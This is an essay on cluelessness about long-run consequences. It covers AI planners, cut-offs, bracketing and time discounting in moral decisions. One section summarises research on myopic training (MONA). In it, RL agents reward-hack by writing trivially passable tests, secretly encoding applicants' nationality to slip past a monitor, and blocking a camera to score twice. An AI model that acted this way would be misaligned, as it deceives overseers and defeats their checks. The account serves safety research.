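Whether the far future is a problem for an AI planner depends on its instructions. Suppose a bank tells its planner to maximize profit on a loan that ends in five years. The instruction sets what to count and when to stop, as it does for Finnis's engineers looking for the cheapest bridge. The planner may be wrong about whether the borrower will repay, but that is ordinary uncertainty, and the bank has thousands of past loans to learn from.

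Suppose the bank tells its AI planner to maximize profit forever. Profit is a single scale, so Finnis's main objection doesn't apply. But generous lending might make the region richer over the next century, or it might feed a boom that ends in a crash and ruins the bank. There are serious reasons on both sides, much as there are about the effects of bednets on population. The evidence doesn't settle whether generous lending would be more profitable in the long run, even though the planner's goal is clear.

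If the instruction is to improve the world by lending, the values are open to dispute as well. Card and Smith imagine someone whose relative asks for a small loan. People would normally decide based on the immediate effects, though the relative might start a business that changes many lives. A consequentialist would also consider every other use of the money, including lending it to someone in greater need. A planner that did this would have to compare one family's home with another's education, and its developers would have to specify in its reward how much weight each gets. Finnis would say that the developers had chosen those weights rather than discovered them. Card and Smith largely agree that there are no neutral weights to discover, and they call the valuation of outcomes "inherently contested and political".

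Most AI planners have definite tasks, so the objection applies to the calculations of very few real systems. But the five-year loan still affects who moves to the town, who meets whom and what the region is like in a century. The planner leaves these effects out because they aren't part of its reward. The managers who decided to use the planner still face the problem, since they are as clueless about these effects as any other donor or lender.

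### A number for every action

A standard planner's formula produces a number for every action, whether or not the evidence supports one. A planner that is clueless about long-run consequences would therefore act with unfounded confidence, whereas someone in the position of Greaves's donor hesitates.

In the earlier choice between acts A and B, A brings a sure gain of 10 and then a difference of b a year for 1,000 years, and the evidence allows any b from −0.05 to +0.05. Two planners can choose differently, just as two Bayesians can if they settle on different credences. A planner whose training leads it to estimate b at +0.001 scores A at 11 and chooses it, while one that estimates b at −0.02 chooses B. Both could perform equally well on every test that anyone has time to run. A user who saw only the score of 11 could not tell that a slightly different training run might have reversed the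 choice.

When estimates are unreliable, a planner that chooses the action with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate that action's value. Suppose there are 100 possible actions whose true values are all 0, and the planner's estimates have random errors that are typically about 10 in size. The action with the highest estimate will look as if it is worth about 25, and the planner will pick it because its error is the largest in the favourable direction. The expected overestimate grows with the number of options, so a planner that searches more widely than any human could may also overestimate its chosen action by more. The effect is smaller when estimates are accurate, as they can be for five-year loans, and is likely to be severe for effects that no one has ever observed.

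Orthodox Bayesians would see nothing wrong with assigning every action an expected value. They could add that a well-designed planner tracks how uncertain that value is. Such a planner can assign probabilities to several models and average their predictions. It can also calculate that it would benefit from finding out which model is right, and so devote resources to research before acting.

Weighting the models works well when the planner can learn from past experience how much to trust each one. If one model of borrowers predicted last year's defaults twice as well as another, the planner can give it more weight. For the choice between A and B, the evidence doesn't determine the weights, so the developers would have to pick them for convenience. They can train the planner to be less confident when its predictions fail, but only on results that arrive while they are still monitoring it.

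### Planning for the worst model

Robust planning is another way engineers deal with a doubtful model. The planner uses a set of models without giving them weights, scores each plan by its worst result across the models, and chooses the plan with the best score. The set of models plays the same role as the set of probability functions that represents an agent's imprecise credences.

In the factory example, robust planning prevents one bad decision but can lead to another. Suppose the planner knows only that the machine's chance of breaking down each hour is between 0 and 2 in 1,000. The machine is then worth between about 334 and 1,000, and a robust planner values it at 334. It would accept the dealer's slower machine, worth 600, and so avoid the ordinary planner's mistake, but it would also accept one worth only 400. If the true chance of breaking down is 1 in 1,000, that second swap loses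 the factory about 100.

Mogensen finds the same worst-case rule far too pessimistic for donors. It would choose A over B only if A's sure gain were more than 50 instead of 10. Some robust planners use a milder rule, which gives a different answer on the same evidence. It is based on regret, the amount by which an option could turn out worse than the alternative.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
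| Highest average, with all values of b equally likely | 10 | 0 | A |
| Best worst case | −40 | 0 | B |
| Smallest possible regret | 40 | 60 | A |

A robust planner still needs an assumption that goes beyond the evidence, but the assumption is about how cautious to be rather than about probabilities. This is often an improvement, because the people who use the planner can understand and debate a rule about caution much more easily than thousands of weights inside a trained network.

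Looking for the worst case over many steps has another drawback. A delivery planner might know that one of two roads will be flooded all day, but not which. If it sends one van along the north road in the morning and another along the south road in the afternoon, exactly one will get through, so one load is certain to arrive. This is clearly better than the alternative, a barge that carries 0.8 of a load.

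Many robust planners nevertheless choose the barge, because they work through a plan one step at a time and assume the worst separately at each step. The worst case is a flood on the north road in the morning and a flood on the south road in the afternoon, so the planner calculates that neither van will arrive, even though its information rules out that combination. Engineers often accept this because treating the steps separately makes the calculation much easier. If the planner has to account for the same road being flooded all day, finding the best plan can become intractable in Stenseke's sense.

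The result also depends on which models are in the set. A cautious developer might train several models of different designs and treat disagreement among their forecasts as a measure of uncertainty, but the weather models show how this can fail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no butterfly effect in any of the AI models they trained on real or simulated weather, although the designs differed a good deal. When such a model is run from almost identical weather conditions, its forecasts stay close together for longer than those of a physics-based model. A planner that relied on a set of these models would find that their forecasts agreed and overestimate how certain the future is. Models trained on the same records can share the same gaps, and adding more of them doesn't reveal what is missing.

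Widening the set of models doesn't help a planner that is supposed to improve the world. If the set includes every model that the evidence can't rule out, it will probably include one on which buying bednets slightly raises the risk of human extinction, and another on which not buying them does. Every option, including doing nothing, is then scored by an imagined disaster of nearly the same size, and the ranking depends on small differences between these disasters. A factory planner doesn't have this problem, because the worst outcome its reward can measure is a machine that earns nothing.

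Developers could instead have the planner stop and ask a person whenever its models disagree about which action is best. This is sensible for loans, where a bank manager may know something about the applicant that the models don't. But a person asked whether to buy bednets for the sake of the next thousand years will have the same mixed evidence as the planner. The person can still decide what to aim for, such as saving children from malaria, which turns the open-ended task into a definite one.

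## Whether a bounded horizon answers the objection

Someone with an open-ended aim, such as doing the most good, can still limit how far ahead they look. The simplest limit is a cut-off time T, with outcomes counted in full up to T and not at all after it.

In the earlier choice, act A brings a sure gain of 10 over act B and then a difference of b each year. The evidence allows any b from −0.05 to +0.05. With a cut-off at T years, A's advantage is 10 + T × b.

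| Cut-off T, in years | A's advantage | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 to 12.5 | A is better |
| 100 | 5 to 15 | A is better |
| 300 | −5 to 25 | None |
| 1,000 | −40 to 60 | None |

For any horizon T shorter than 10 / 0.05 = 200 years, A is the better act whatever the value of b. For longer horizons, the evidence doesn't determine which act is better. So two agents with the same evidence and the same values can disagree about whether the evidence settles the choice, just because one counts consequences over 100 years and the other over 1,000.

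The figure of 200 depends on the example. If the sure gain were 1 instead of 10, the limit would be 20 years. An agent can nearly always get a ranking by making T small enough, so getting one is no evidence that the cut-off is right. Finnis made a similar complaint about officials who consider only the consequences that suit them. The agent needs a reason to stop at T other than wanting a ranking.

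### If later effects cancel

One possible reason to stop at T is that later effects cancel out in expectation. But then the agent expects b to be 0, so A is ahead by 10 with any cut-off or with none, and stopping early only saves work.

*What consequences?*, a post about effective altruism, argues that charity evaluators often rely on some such assumption without stating it. GiveWell, for example, compares programmes by converting their benefits into a common unit based on deaths averted. The comparison is fair if the unmeasured effects are negligible, cancel out, or tend to point the same way as the measured ones. The post gives reasons to doubt that they cancel. In 2017 the Against Malaria Foundation paid for more than 12 million bednets in Uganda. Rebel groups may recruit some of the children saved, or the free imported nets may put local suppliers out of business. Both effects could occur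 within twenty years, so even a short horizon wouldn't exclude them.

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, think exact cancellation would be "a striking coincidence" even in most everyday choices. For instance, getting up early probably makes you more productive, and there is some reason to think the extra productivity would affect the long run. So exact cancellation does not justify a cut-off for effects like b, where the evidence gives the agent no grounds for an expected value of 0.

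### A cut-off as a rule of thumb

Thorstad and Mogensen offer a different reason. They start from the view that long-run effects make up most of the expected value of most acts, and ask how anyone could reasonably ignore them. Their answer resembles the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Suppose Frank buys the shares with the best expected return, but only because mysterious voices told him to. He has done the rational thing by an irrational method. If the rationality of an act can differ from that of the method used to choose it, people might know how they should decide without knowing which option is best.

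Good methods often leave information out, and not only to save effort. Extra information can make predictions worse. Someone predicting how many miles a car will last should consider its make and model, but adding the driver's weight tends to reduce accuracy, because the formula starts to fit accidents of the sample. Statisticians express this as

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance,

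where bias is a tendency to predict too high or too low, and variance is how much the predictions would change with a fresh set of data. Leaving out long-run effects may add bias, but it can remove a great deal of variance.

A bounded horizon can work for A and B. Suppose the true value of b is either −0.02 or +0.02, so over 1,000 years A is either 10 worse than B or 30 better. One agent ignores everything after the sure gain and always chooses A. Another follows a forecast of A's advantage that is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of 50.

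| Chance that b is −0.02 | Average gain from ignoring the future | Average gain from following the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 8.8 |
| 80% | −2 | 1.0 |

If the two values of b are equally likely, an agent that ignores the future does better than one that follows a very poor forecast, and it avoids the effort of forecasting. If the lower value is much more likely, it does worse. So whether ignoring the future is a good rule of thumb depends on how likely each value of b is, which the evidence doesn't settle.

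People normally judge a rule of thumb by its record. Researchers know that predicting a tennis player you have heard of will beat one you haven't works quite well, because they checked it against results. *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* objects that success on this scale gives little reason to expect success over the very long run. Thorstad and Mogensen accept that nobody has observed the long-term effects of getting up early, and count this as a reason not to model them. The lack of observations is a good reason to distrust the models, but it doesn't show that ignoring the effects leads to better choices.

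They recommend no fixed cut-off. A donor with a billion dollars should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of any project meant to improve the distant future. For projects in areas such as global health, they doubt that modelling more than several hundred years adds much. A donor with $500 should let a larger organization decide, if possible. Someone wondering whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and decide quickly based on the short-term effects.

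These recommendations are sensible, and they answer the complaint that maximizing would take up everyone's time. They help the donor with a billion dollars less, because "several hundred years" is already too long a horizon for ranking A and B. Thorstad and Mogensen claim only that it is much clearer how people should make up their minds than how they should act.

They also reject ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some very small threshold, because nobody can tell whether the chance that getting up early changes the distant future is below that threshold.

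### Whether the distant future is the agent's business

An agent with a definite goal, like the bank's planner for five-year loans, can ignore the 23rd century because what happens then is irrelevant to its goal. An agent whose goal is the greatest total good doesn't have this reason, because every good or bad effect changes the total, whenever it occurs.

Even limited responsibilities rarely end on a fixed date. An engineer who designs a dam has a duty to consider whether it will collapse in 150 years, but not how the building work will affect birth rates next year. Her responsibility depends on the kind of effect and her part in it. A 100-year cut-off would therefore be wrong in both cases, because it excludes the collapse and includes the births.

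### Bracketing

When an effect will occur is also a poor guide to whether an agent is clueless about it. People can predict that a badly sealed waste pit will leak in 300 years, but they can't agree on how bednets will affect the population in 30 years. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects the agent is clueless about, regardless of when they occur.

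The version they prefer works as follows:

1. List everyone the choice might affect.
2. Find the groups of people for whom the evidence does rank the options, meaning that every probability function in the agent's set agrees about which option is at least as good for the group as a whole.
3. Keep only the groups that can't take in anyone else without losing that agreement.
4. Prefer one option to another if it is at least as good for all of these largest groups and better for at least one. If the groups disagree, there is no ranking.

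Their main example is Mogensen's choice between bednets and Make-A-Wish. Bednets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and a wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations get −100 if the world's resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% with Make-A-Wish, but with bednets it could be anything from 20% to 80%.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future generations | Total |
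|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 20 | −60 to 30 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

(In the paper the range for bednets starts at 30%. Bednets would then never be better for future generations than Make-A-Wish, and usually worse, so by the paper's own definition future generations would count against them and the example would fail. Starting the range at 20% repairs it.)

The donations can't be ranked by their totals. The largest group for which they can be ranked is the two children together, and for that group bednets do better by 10 to 1.

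Bracketing also ranks A above B without any cut-off. If the sure gain and each later year count as separate places where value can occur, the sure gain plus any 200 later years favours A on every value of b, because even the worst b can't outweigh the gain in that time. Adding another year makes the ranking depend on b, as it does for any group of later years without the sure gain. The largest groups whose ranking doesn't depend on b therefore all favour A.

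Kollin and colleagues also consider a simpler version that looks at people one at a time, sets aside each person for whom the options have no ranking, and adds up the effects on the rest. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Bob or Carol, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. The other gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Carol would have missed out. The simpler version sets aside Bob and Carol, since neither option is clearly better for either of them, and favors the first option for Ann's sake. Kollin and colleagues reject this version because, whatever happens, the first option produces a total of 11 and the second produces 20.

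*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second place in the cluelessness competition, defends it. Ann is the only person who could complain about the choice on her own behalf, and the essay holds that altruists should care about individuals rather than totals. That view is possible, but it would be little help to a maximizer, who knows that the second option does more good.

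The preferred version has problems too, because the largest groups can disagree. *Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025) gives an example in which eating less meat spares farmed animals but may leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may be bad on the whole. If nobody can weigh the two effects, one group favours eating less meat, another favours eating more, and the agent is as clueless as before.

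This is especially likely if the groups consist of persons. Donating would bring some happy people into existence and prevent others from existing, so the first group counts in favour of donating and the second counts against it. Clifton thinks grouping by regions of space and time would give more useful answers, but admits that such regions don't seem to matter morally.

Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Suppose options X, Y and Z give Dan 2, 1 and 0 for certain. Eve gets 2, 20 and 10 from them if some event happens, and 10, 2 and 20 if it doesn't. The event's probability is again completely unknown. Between X and Y, only the comparison of Dan's welfare is definite, so X wins. Y beats Z in the same way. But Z beats X, because Z's total is higher whether or not the event happens. An agent with circular rankings might pay for a series of swaps and end up with something slightly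 worse than it started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out any plan that requires a choice that is worse in total on every probability function. They aren't confident that their rule for sequences of choices is the best one, and Clifton says they have no satisfactory account of when to gather information that could change the groups.

A deeper doubt is whether the result should carry much weight. DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, had earlier written that he still cares about the effects he can't weigh, so he wasn't sure he saw "the moral urgency" of acting on the others. *Impartial Partially* replies that nobody has this worry when a vast benefit and an equally vast harm are each exactly 50% likely. But in that case the agent knows the expected difference is zero. In the choice between A and B, the evidence permits an expected loss of 40, and bracketing treats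 that loss as zero.

Clifton stresses that bracketing is a separate theory of what people ought to do, not a shortcut for maximizing expected value. It may well be a good theory, but anyone who adopts it because of cluelessness has accepted the objection to maximizing.

### Training an agent to look one step ahead

AI developers have a further reason to prefer a short horizon, since a short-sighted agent may be safer. In reinforcement learning, an agent can get a high reward in a way its designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Some reward hacks take several steps, with an early action that looks harmless but makes a later reward easier to get, and people may not be able to spot them.

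Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method meant to remove the incentive for such plans. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximizes its reward now plus all its expected later rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximize

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer, a person or another AI system, scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. Later rewards don't affect how the agent learns to choose this step, so it gains nothing in training by setting up a trick for later.

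The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. In one, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could pass without solving the whole problem. It received more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. (The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.)

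In another task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to lend, using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten application. For a Welsh teacher it described the loan as small compared with her income, but for an English teacher with the same finances it added a warning about her low disposable income. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

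In the last task, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a simple grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and score twice. The one-step agent pushed in one box, while agents trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

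### Who supplies the foresight

MONA shortens the agent's horizon, but someone still has to judge what each step will lead to. In the grid, the researchers calculated the approval scores from a policy that already did the task properly. Overseers can also judge many real tasks that take a few steps or a few weeks. But an overseer asked to judge a bednet donation by its effects over 1,000 years has the same conflicting evidence as Greaves's donor, so the agent could learn different choices from different overseers.

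The method relies on the overseer's forecasts, because approval has to depend on whether a step looks good in advance rather than on how it turns out. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. The agent again learned to covertly pass along nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could ask a research team or set up a prediction market. This would help where better forecasts are possible. But they warn that traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve the trick without understanding it.

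Handing the judgment to an overseer still helps because it gives the agent less incentive to pursue plans that only it understands. But the agent may also miss good plans that people don't understand, and partly for this reason Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of 2025. They also point out that the method can't prevent a harmful trick that takes only one step.

Safety can be a good reason to give an agent a short horizon, but it is no reason to think that later effects don't matter. Developers who choose a short horizon for safety do so because they worry about what a far-sighted agent might eventually cause.

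### Costs pushed past the cut-off

A cut-off can lead to bad decisions even when the agent knows the long-run consequences. Suppose a factory's planner has to deal with an old chemical tank and knows exactly what each option will cost, but counts only the costs that fall within the next ten years.

| Option | Cost now | Later cost | Cost the planner counts | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the tank | 5 | None | 5 | 5 |
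| Cheap patch | 1 | Leak costing 100 in year 9 | 101 | 101 |
| Strong patch | 2 | Leak costing 150 in year 11 | 2 | 152 |

The planner chooses the strong patch, the worst of the three options. It searches for the lowest counted cost, and moving a cost from year 9 to year 11 lowers the count as much as preventing it would. This requires no intent to deceive. The more options a planner can search, the more likely it is to find one like this. Bracketing would avoid this mistake, because nobody is clueless about the leak.

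A planner that recalculates every year can still keep postponing the leak. After a year, its ten-year horizon includes the leak. It could replace the tank for 5, but another strong patch costs only 2 and moves the leak to year 12, just beyond the horizon. If it patches every year, by the third patch it has spent 6, more than a new tank would have cost, and the tank will still leak.

The usual remedy is to add an estimate of how things will stand at the cut-off. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar version of MONA, in which the agent adds up its rewards over a set number of steps, ignores later ones, and adds the overseer's approval of what it does next. This works well for the tank, since any inspector could value a tank about to leak as a liability of 150. For A and B with a cut-off at 100 years, the estimate has to cover the other 900 years, which are worth 900 × b, or anything from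 −45 to +45. Adding that to A's advantage of 5 to 15 brings back the range of −40 to 60.

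## Whether discounting the future answers the objection

A cut-off counts one year in full and the next not at all. Discounting is more gradual: each year counts for slightly less than the year before, and no year ever counts for nothing. With a constant discount factor γ, the weights of all future years add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, a discount rate of 1% a year, the whole endless future weighs as much as 100 undiscounted years.

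An agent might discount the future because it thinks later welfare matters less, a view known as pure time preference. It might instead think that the future may never arrive, or that the effects of its act may not last. Or it might care about the whole future but plan as if it didn't, because its model of later years is unreliable. The calculation is the same whatever the reason, but whether discounting answers the objection depends on why the agent does it.

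### What constant discounting does to the sums

Suppose that in the earlier choice between acts A and B, the yearly difference b, which could be anywhere from −0.05 to +0.05, continues forever. A's discounted advantage, including its sure gain of 10, is then 10 + b/(1 − γ).

| γ | Total weight of the future | A's advantage | Spread of hidden effects | Weight of a harm 500 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
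| 0.985 | 67 | 6.7 to 13.3 | 5.8 | 0.05% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 to 15 | 7.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0 to 20 | 10 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | −40 to 60 | 22 | 61% |

Act A is better than the alternative for every value of b if the discount rate is above 0.5% a year. Below that rate, the evidence doesn't determine which act is better.

The first and last rows match the rates in a well-known dispute about climate policy. Mogensen (2019) recounts in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* that the economist William Nordhaus set pure time preference at 1.5% a year, while Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference and kept only 0.1% to allow for the risk of human extinction. The evidence favours A at Nordhaus's rate and neither act at Stern's. According to the Cato Institute, different discount rates also largely explain why the official American estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide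 fell to $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and rose to $190 under Joe Biden.

The fourth column concerns Lenman's hidden effects. Without discounting, their total tends to move further from zero as the future gets longer. If each year brings one independent effect of +1 or −1, discounting limits the standard deviation of the total to 1/√(1 − γ²), however long the future lasts. At γ = 0.99 this limit is about 7, so an act with a visible benefit of 1 has roughly a 56% chance of being better overall. That is higher than the 50.04% chance with a million undiscounted effects, but still close to even odds.

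Both results depend on the yearly effects staying about the same size. If the possible effects grow by 2% a year and the discount rate is 1%, each year's term is 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 times the one before, and the sum grows without limit. In the case of A and B, a loss that starts at 0.05 a year and grows at this rate cancels the sure gain in a little over 110 years. Such growth is plausible in the short run. If the number of changed births doubles every 30 years, it grows by more than 2% a year, though this can't continue once an act has changed everyone who will be born. A discount rate above 2% would make the sum finite again, but choosing a rate for that reason is no better justified than choosing a cut-off in order to get a ranking.

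Discounting can also settle comparisons that otherwise have no answer, such as those where the running total never converges. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a paper on planning energy systems, gives an example with two options whose costs both rise steadily, except that one option's costs swing above and below the other's. Without discounting, the cheaper option keeps changing as the planner looks further ahead. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the choice settles once the planner looks about 17 years ahead. At −1%, which gives later years more weight, the swings get bigger. Whether an answer produced by discounting addresses the agent's own question depends on why the agent discounts.

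### Whether later welfare matters less

The economist and philosopher Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones, and said that discounting them was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He also warned against confusing this with discounting money. A pound today can earn interest, and if people grow richer, an extra pound will do less for them later. The usual formula, named after him, keeps the two apart:

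discount rate for consumption = δ + η × g,

where g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the rate of pure time preference. With g at 2%, η at 1 and δ at 0, an economist discounts future consumption by 2% a year and future welfare not at all. The gains and losses in the case of A and B are already amounts of welfare, so only δ applies to them. A donor can't simply borrow a market interest rate.

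Most moral philosophers agree with Ramsey about δ, including opponents of utilitarianism. Simon Caney, whom Mogensen quotes, argues that a person's place in time doesn't make their needs less pressing. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives the example of escaped radiation. If we can predict that it will kill people later, we seem to have some reason to act differently. The economist Kenneth Arrow noted that policy on nuclear waste seems to reflect this view. Rules that require the chance of a leak within ten thousand years to be very small imply almost no discounting, since even a modest rate gives virtually no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away.

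Suppose the town choosing between two waste pits discounts the future at γ = 0.99 per year. A hundred deaths from a leak in 300 years then count for about as much as five deaths today, even though the council isn't clueless about the leak. Pure time preference is a poor remedy for ignorance because it shrinks effects that people can foresee just as much as effects they can't.

Refusing to discount has awkward results too. Ramsey calculated that a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Some people take this as a reason to discount, but if the problem is that the present generation would have to give up too much, a limit on what anyone must sacrifice addresses it directly, without treating a death in 2500 as less bad than a death next year.

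Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the minority view. In one example, a woman trapped in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should stop the first. Lloyd compares closeness in time to the ties between relatives, friends or fellow citizens, which many philosophers think strengthen our duties.

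The intuition about the bunker supports only a small discount. She needs a rate of just 0.26% a year to prefer saving the 5,000, because 6,000 × 0.9974⁷⁰ is about 5,000. At that rate, the future has a total weight of about 384 and A's advantage over B ranges from −9 to +29, so someone can share the intuition and still have no ranking of A and B.

Survey evidence is mixed on whether people discount future lives. Lloyd discusses a survey by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match saving 100 now, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Lloyd explains the difference by saying that two deaths can be equally bad even though the duty to prevent the nearer one is stronger.

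That explanation may be right, but it doesn't help the maximizing agent that the objection targets, because that agent adds up how good and bad the outcomes are, and on Lloyd's reading people think the two deaths are equally bad. Lloyd also argues that a plausible discount function has to level off above zero, so the distant future always keeps some weight. Suppose the weight falls by 1% a year until it reaches 1% and then stays there. The total weight still passes 200 after about 10,600 years, and if the difference b lasts that long, A and B are unranked again.

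Mogensen defends discounting differently. People may care more about their children than about their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than about later descendants. Caring less about later generations could then be a kind of partiality, without implying that later people have a lower moral status. Derek Parfit had replied in 1984 that family ties don't excuse inflicting grave harm and would justify only a discount rate that falls with time, and he and Tyler Cowen repeated this reply in 1992. Mogensen thinks special relationships do affect the morality of harm. It seems worse, for example, to steer a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto a stranger.

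A more obvious limitation is that most future people will be the descendants of strangers. Mogensen answers that this matters much less when humanity decides something together, as with climate change, because the next generation are the children of the people deciding. This is probably the strongest argument for pure time preference, but it doesn't help an impartial donor, who aims to count everyone equally. Discounting may not be enough even for a partial donor. If concern halves with each generation while the number of descendants doubles, every generation as a whole keeps the same weight, and their total weight again has no limit.

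Pure time preference therefore doesn't answer the objection for an impartial maximizer. The agent has decided to care less about the next thousand years, but it still doesn't know whether act A makes them better or worse. An agent that really does care less about the future, for reasons that don't depend on cluelessness, can justifiably rank A above B, but it isn't maximizing the good of everyone.

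### Effects that may not last

Giving less weight to an effect because it may not happen is part of calculating expected value. If the effects of an act have a 1% chance of ending each year, the chance that they last a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The agent values a year of welfare in 2500 as much as a year now, then multiplies that value by the chance that its act still makes a difference by then.

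In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney works out what this means for the far future. He imagines a philanthropist who can spend $1 million on public health, which yields about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on research to reduce the risk that civilization is destroyed. Tarsney takes the 10,000 years as one unit of value. The research raises the chance that there is a civilization 1,000 years from now by p, and Tarsney counts only what happens after that.

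Even if the research succeeds, its effect can end. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilization it saved. Or another intelligent species might have replaced humans if they had died out. After any such event, it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. Such events arrive at a rate of r a year, so the chance that none has happened within t years is e^(−rt), and r works as a discount rate.

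If humanity stays on Earth, the value of the research is close to

p × v / r,

where v is the value of civilization each year. Tarsney sets v at 600,000 units, or 6 billion years of healthy life. To estimate p, he assumes that if all humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chances by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He picks low figures on purpose, to make the case for the research as hard as he reasonably can.

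In a second model, people begin settling other stars in about a thousand years. They spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The value becomes

p × ∫ (v + u × n(t)) e^(−rt) dt,

where u is the yearly value of each settled star, 30,000 units, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. That number grows with the cube of time, though more slowly once the settlers leave the Milky Way.

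| r, per year | Value of the research if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

Public health is worth 1 in every row. If humanity stays on Earth, the research is worth more only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million, which Tarsney considers a very demanding condition. If humanity settles the stars, the threshold is about 1.35 in 10,000, and he finds it plausible but not obvious that r is below that. The totals stay finite because any constant discount rate eventually outpaces growth with the cube of time, whereas only a rate above 2% would outpace growth of 2% a year.

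These results give the clueless donor some help. If the effects of bednets on population fade at more than 0.5% a year, the rate required in the case of A and B, the sure gain outweighs all later effects, and the donor hasn't ignored any of them. But the rate is an empirical question, and estimates of it are extremely uncertain. Tarsney is fairly confident that r is below 1 in 100 for the survival of civilization, but he can't rule out a rate so low that it would hardly matter over a hundred trillion years.

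### When the rate itself is uncertain

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that an agent who is uncertain about the rate should average the discount factors rather than the rates. He was writing about interest rates and long-term environmental projects, but the mathematics applies to hazards too.

Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that effects fade by 0.1% a year and by 2% a year. After 200 years, an effect keeps 82% of its weight if the low rate is correct and less than 2% if the high one is. Nearly all the remaining weight comes from the low-rate possibility, so from then on the average weight falls at close to 0.1% a year rather than 1.05%, the average of the two rates.

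| Years from now | Effective yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 100 | 0.34% |
| 200 | 0.14% |
| 500 | 0.10% |

In Weitzman's proof, the effective discount rate at any time is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times the discount factor it implies. As time passes, this average approaches the lowest possible rate, however improbable that rate was at the start.

This changes the comparison between A and B. If the agent uses the average rate of 1.05%, the future has a total weight of about 95 and A is ahead by 5 to 15. If the agent correctly averages the discount factors instead, the weight is (1,000 + 50)/2 = 525, and A could be anywhere from 16 behind to 36 ahead. Using a single best guess at the rate can therefore make the evidence look decisive when it doesn't settle which option is better. Adding even a 1% credence that effects never fade would make the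 total weight infinite.

For money, the result depends on what is averaged. Weitzman averages the value today of a future dollar. Averaging what a dollar today will grow into gives the opposite result, because the highest interest rate dominates that average. Hazards don't raise this difficulty, because the chance that an effect lasts 500 years is the average of the chances under each possible hazard rate.

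Ramsey insisted on a constant discount rate. He pointed out that if people discounted the first fifty years more steeply than later ones, they would weigh enjoyments in 2000 against those in 2050 differently from the people alive in 2000. A falling rate of pure time preference does lead to this conflict, but a rate that falls because the hazard is uncertain need not. Anyone who reaches the year 2200 with the effect still in place has evidence that the hazard was low, and will revise their estimate to the lower rate that the earlier agent had planned on.

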